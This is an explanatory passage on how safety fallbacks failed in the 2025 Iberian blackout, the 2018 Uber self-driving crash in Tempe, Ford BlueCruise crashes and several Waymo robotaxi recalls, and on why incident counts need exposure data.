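The rules required a Spanish plant to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when it had entered service. Some plants disconnected too early. Power Magazine reports that some relays had thresholds below the required limits, and that others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. According to Enlit World, some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid. Voltage can be higher there, so a relay with the correct threshold may still trip early. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports at least ten trips that did not comply with the requirements.

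Other plants could disconnect without breaking any rule. Spain allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, whereas the upper limit in Portugal was 420 kV. A plant with a limit of 435 kV could therefore reach its permitted disconnection point while the grid was still within its permitted range. Correcting every non-compliant relay would not have fixed this problem. The panel's slides make the same distinction, describing many protection settings as either different from the requirements or out of line with what the grid needed.

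T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the 928 MW group, so it is unclear which description applies to a large part of the lost generation. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) notes that some information from Spanish companies was still missing when the panel published its factual report in October 2025.

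The division affects who is held responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more "incorrect" disconnections. It has an interest in blaming the disconnections, because the alternative explanation is that the grid it operated had too little voltage control. The panel found evidence for both explanations. Some conventional power stations also failed to absorb reactive power as required, and the rules did not penalize them financially for this.

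### Fallbacks that came too late in Spain

One of the grid's two further defences against a disturbance of this size was to disconnect customers automatically when the frequency fell. Spain and Portugal both use this system, which is meant for a shortage of generation, and the panel found that it worked as designed. But the frequency fell only after more than 2,000 MW had tripped on high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on transmission lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the system may have made the problem worse.

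The other defence was a set of *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. Operators had disconnected some of them when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. The plants near Badajoz disconnected 76 seconds after the final voltage rise began. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that nobody identified a risk as the voltage approached critical levels, so staff had less than 76 seconds to act on an alarm.

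The panel's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more energy stored in rotating machines would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid. Its recommendations therefore include automatic control of the reactors, voltage control by renewable plants, and a wider margin between the grid's limits and the points at which plants disconnect. Several failures combined in this case. Operators had no effective early alarm, trigger rules at some plants were too sensitive, an override worsened the disturbance, and the recipients of control were too slow or designed for another emergency.

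### Single cases and unrecorded successes

One accident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. Three Pitot probes can fail together in ice crystals, for example, and grid frequency can change quickly without an island having formed. A single case can also reveal an interaction that tests of separate parts would miss, such as a stall warning that stops in a deep stall and returns when the pilot starts to recover.

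Estimating how often a failure will recur also requires a count of the times it did not happen. The ATSB had such a count for Qantas 72, the only known pitch-down caused by this flaw in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. One event in that many hours is still compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 5 million hours and one in a billion.

To judge from Air France 447 whether pilots can safely take over from automation, we also need to know how many other crews lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise and flew on safely. If 99 crews in 100 did so, accident reports would still cover only the other one, and someone who read only those reports might conclude that handing control to pilots never works. The BEA's investigation included a study of other flights on which A330s and A340s had unreliable airspeed readings in cruise. Such comparisons can show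 which features of the accident were unusual and which were also present on flights that landed normally.

Weather and renewable output in Spain were typical for spring on 28 April 2025, the day of the blackout. The faulty relay settings that investigators list as a cause were presumably also present at plants on the days before, when the grid stayed up. The settings may have been necessary for the blackout, but they can't have been sufficient. Investigators who look only at the day of the collapse may give too much weight to weaknesses that are common and usually harmless.

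Small incidents provide some of the missing cases. NESO's slides on the British relays include a real event from May 2016 on a 400 kV line, three years before the power cut. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation. The recommendation is voluntary, but these checks would expose a wrong setting while the rest of the grid can still absorb its effect.

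## Investigations of automated-driving failures

Automated cars record what their sensors measure and what their software plans, so investigators can often time a failed override to within a fraction of a second. The amount of this data that becomes public varies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, whereas most of the facts about recent failures of Waymo's driverless taxis come from Waymo.

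### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence.

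| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one. |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
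| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking. |
| 1 | The operator looks back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left. The car is travelling at 39 mph (17 m/s). |

The car first detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But its software discarded an object's track whenever the object's classification changed, and Herzberg's changed repeatedly. Without a track, the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new track, the software treated her as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It therefore didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

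### Action suppression

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back all braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The software didn't alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it included the delay because it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

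After the one-second suppression, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently. If a car needs to brake harder than 7 m/s² to avoid a stationary obstacle, it needs to brake even harder after another second at the same speed. Hard braking could therefore follow a suppression only if the hazard had moved or the car had already slowed, so the rule left most emergencies to the operator.

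Without the suppression, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg. From 20 m/s, braking to a stop within both limits takes about 41 m, so the software had to start braking about two seconds before reaching her. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, with a little over 20 m left. If it had braked at once within its limits, it would have hit her at about 14 m/s instead of 17. If the brakes could have reached 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 9 m/s, and she would have had slightly longer to walk clear.

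Removing the suppression alone would not have achieved even this, because the software never braked hard just to make a collision less severe. Without the suppression, the alert would have sounded a second earlier, at about the time the operator looked up anyway.

It mattered more that the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past it, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

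Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. The system was also designed to handle pedestrians at vehicle speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going 43 to 44 mph. Even so, the result suggests that hard braking could have helped with little more than a second left.

The operator had the best chance of preventing the crash. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg at least 5.6 seconds before impact. The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so she could have started braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped. That left her around 4.5 seconds to react, compared with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds in experiments. But she was looking down for most of that time, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision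 as contributing causes.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Long periods without trouble make it harder to keep watching. Less than five months earlier, Uber had also removed a safeguard by cutting the crew from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). Managers could check on operators through a camera inside the car, but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem.

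Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. The company also made Volvo's emergency braking available alongside its own system. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

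### Driver monitoring and the BlueCruise crashes

A camera that continuously checks the driver's gaze might have detected the Tempe operator's inattention. In the three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. A monitor that warned after 3 seconds would have given seven warnings, the last about 3 seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to start braking just under two seconds after that warning at the latest.

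Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system for motorways, monitors the driver, who has to keep watching the road. In March 2026 the NTSB completed its investigation of two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Neither the system nor the driver braked, and driver monitoring failed as a safeguard.

A gaze camera can measure where the driver's eyes point, but a driver can look straight at a stopped car without noticing it. Shortening the time a driver may look away before a warning reduces the delay but causes more false alarms. Even with a 3-second limit, a car at 70 mph (31 m/s) travels 94 m before the warning.

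Assuming that the driver is attentive can make such a system look safer than it is. Suppose the automation misses 1 stationary vehicle in 1,000 and an attentive driver also misses 1 in 1,000. If the two are independent, both miss about 1 in a million. But suppose the driver would look away 34% of the time, as the Tempe operator did while her car was moving, and a monitor prevents nine-tenths of that. The driver still looks away 3.4% of the time, and both miss about 35 in a million. The monitor cuts the risk tenfold, but the risk is still 35 times as high as with an attentive driver.

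### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so they escalate decisions to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street and added to the congestion.

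These facts all come from Waymo, which gives no number for the requests, the staff or the delays. An example queue with assumed numbers shows how such a backlog can arise. It has 300 cars on the road and four staff who each take a minute on average to answer a request, so together they can handle four requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 150 minutes, which makes two requests a minute in total. During the power cut, each car also reaches a dark signal every 10 minutes, which makes 7,200 crossings in four hours, close to Waymo's total.

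| | Ordinary day | Asks at 1 dark signal in 20 | Asks at 1 dark signal in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute at first | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Cars stopped at any time, once the queue settles | 2 | about 8 | 60 |
| Average time stopped | about 1 minute | just over 2 minutes | 15 minutes |

At one request per 20 dark signals, staff are busy but keep up. At one per 10, requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, and about 40 cars are stopped after an hour. The queue eventually levels off, with a fifth of the fleet stopped, only because stopped cars make no new requests. In reality, more cars could stop, because a stopped car can block others, which may then ask for help too.

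The power cut overwhelmed staff because it triggered the request rule across the city at once, much as a single disturbance tripped relays all over the British grid. The same rule would cause no trouble if only one signal failed. If one car a minute reached that signal and one in 10 asked for help, staff would get one extra request every 10 minutes.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its fix gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark signals "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. In the example, halving the requests at dark signals would prevent the backlog, and so would adding two staff. But fewer requests give staff fewer chances to catch a mistake, and Waymo has published no figures on how often staff had told a car to wait.

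In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises what the cars did while they waited. He argues that a stop in an active traffic lane shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not stop there. He would then classify the system as depending on a person for its fallback, a lower level of automation than Waymo claims. He also speculates that companies manage their queues of requests badly, which makes delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain. For instance, one robotaxi may have to move before another can, and software that treats every car separately could miss this.

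Smith also calls for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed staff and lost communications, and for much fuller disclosure. Waymo confirmed a backlog, but its account doesn't show whether the main problem was too few staff or a poorly managed queue, and these need different remedies.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Manufacturers write these reports for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, so this account is Waymo's own. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and nobody was hurt.

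The detector worked here, but the override that followed was the wrong one. Slowing down is appropriate on a slippery road, but on a flooded road a car that only slows down still enters the water.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which all had the same fault because they ran the same driving software. Its interim remedy kept the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and asked for an amended report. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. Restrictions based on forecasts and maps can fail when a road floods outside the predicted area, leaving the car's own response as the only protection.

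Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had already reduced its fleet and suspended the service soon after 11 a.m. According to the mayor, at least five cars had stopped in flooded streets. One of them, with a passenger inside, stood at an intersection for half an hour before staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane.

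These cars stopped, which is safer for the passengers than driving into deep water, but some blocked traffic. Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. before the cars could get stuck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). An override based on a forecast has no detection delay, but it interrupts service even if the streets stay dry.

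### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

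The report gives two possible reasons for the May events. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem, because a car that recognises the cones may still drive between them if its software ranks the risk from a nearby lorry higher. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger in one of the cars in May told CBS San Francisco that it sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

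Waymo decided on a recall in June. Its new software was meant to improve recognition and priorities, and to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company also expanded remote staff's ability to help cars that have entered one. If the same staff answer requests about dark traffic signals, helping cars in construction zones adds to their workload during a power cut. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

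The problem then recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in this manoeuvre a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes so that no one can overtake. Software that looks for free space may find plenty ahead of the patrol car, where the road is clear.

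California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is staying off freeways. Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

### Police hand signals

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-news site AutoSpies, describes a crash on 8 May 2026. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms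 that the car lost sight of the officer before the collision.

An officer's signal to stop starts a new regime, which lasts until the officer waves the car on. The car apparently treated losing sight of the officer as evidence that the old regime had returned, although the signal still applied. Uber's software made a similar mistake when it discarded Herzberg's track. Both systems lost information that was still true. Returning to normal driving late is safer than returning early, as it is after a stop on ice. Waymo finished installing its update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

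A fault can persist after a software update meant to fix it. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### Incident counts without exposure

Calculating an error rate from these incidents, as from the aircraft accidents, requires the *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. For the flooded streets of 18 November, this would be the number of times a Waymo car met deep water. Five stranded cars would mean a failure rate of 10% if there were 50 such encounters, but 0.1% if there were 5,000. For the power cut, Waymo published a figure close to the exposure, the 7,000 dark signals, but not the number of cars that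 got stuck.

Waymo's filings list 13 freeway incidents between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, two periods of almost equal length. These counts are not enough to judge the effect of the June software without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed in each period. If the cars passed twice as many in the autumn, the rate per closed lane fell by more than half, and if they passed half as many, it rose by about 70%. Waymo also restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and the two recalls may not define an incident in the same way.

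The events are also not independent. Seven cars running the same software entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, possibly at the same roadworks. They may be one failure repeated seven times, which would make them weaker evidence about the long-run rate than seven failures in different places. The next unusual roadworks could lead to no failures or many more than seven.

Overall crash rates per mile can hide failures in rare conditions. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If only one mile in 100,000 were flooded, a car that failed on every flooded mile would add one failure per 100,000 miles, and most of those failures might strand the car without causing a serious crash. The serious-crash rate could therefore stay low even if the override never worked in floods. To measure how well the override works, Waymo would have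 to report how often its cars met each kind of hazard, what they did, and how many of their stops were unnecessary.
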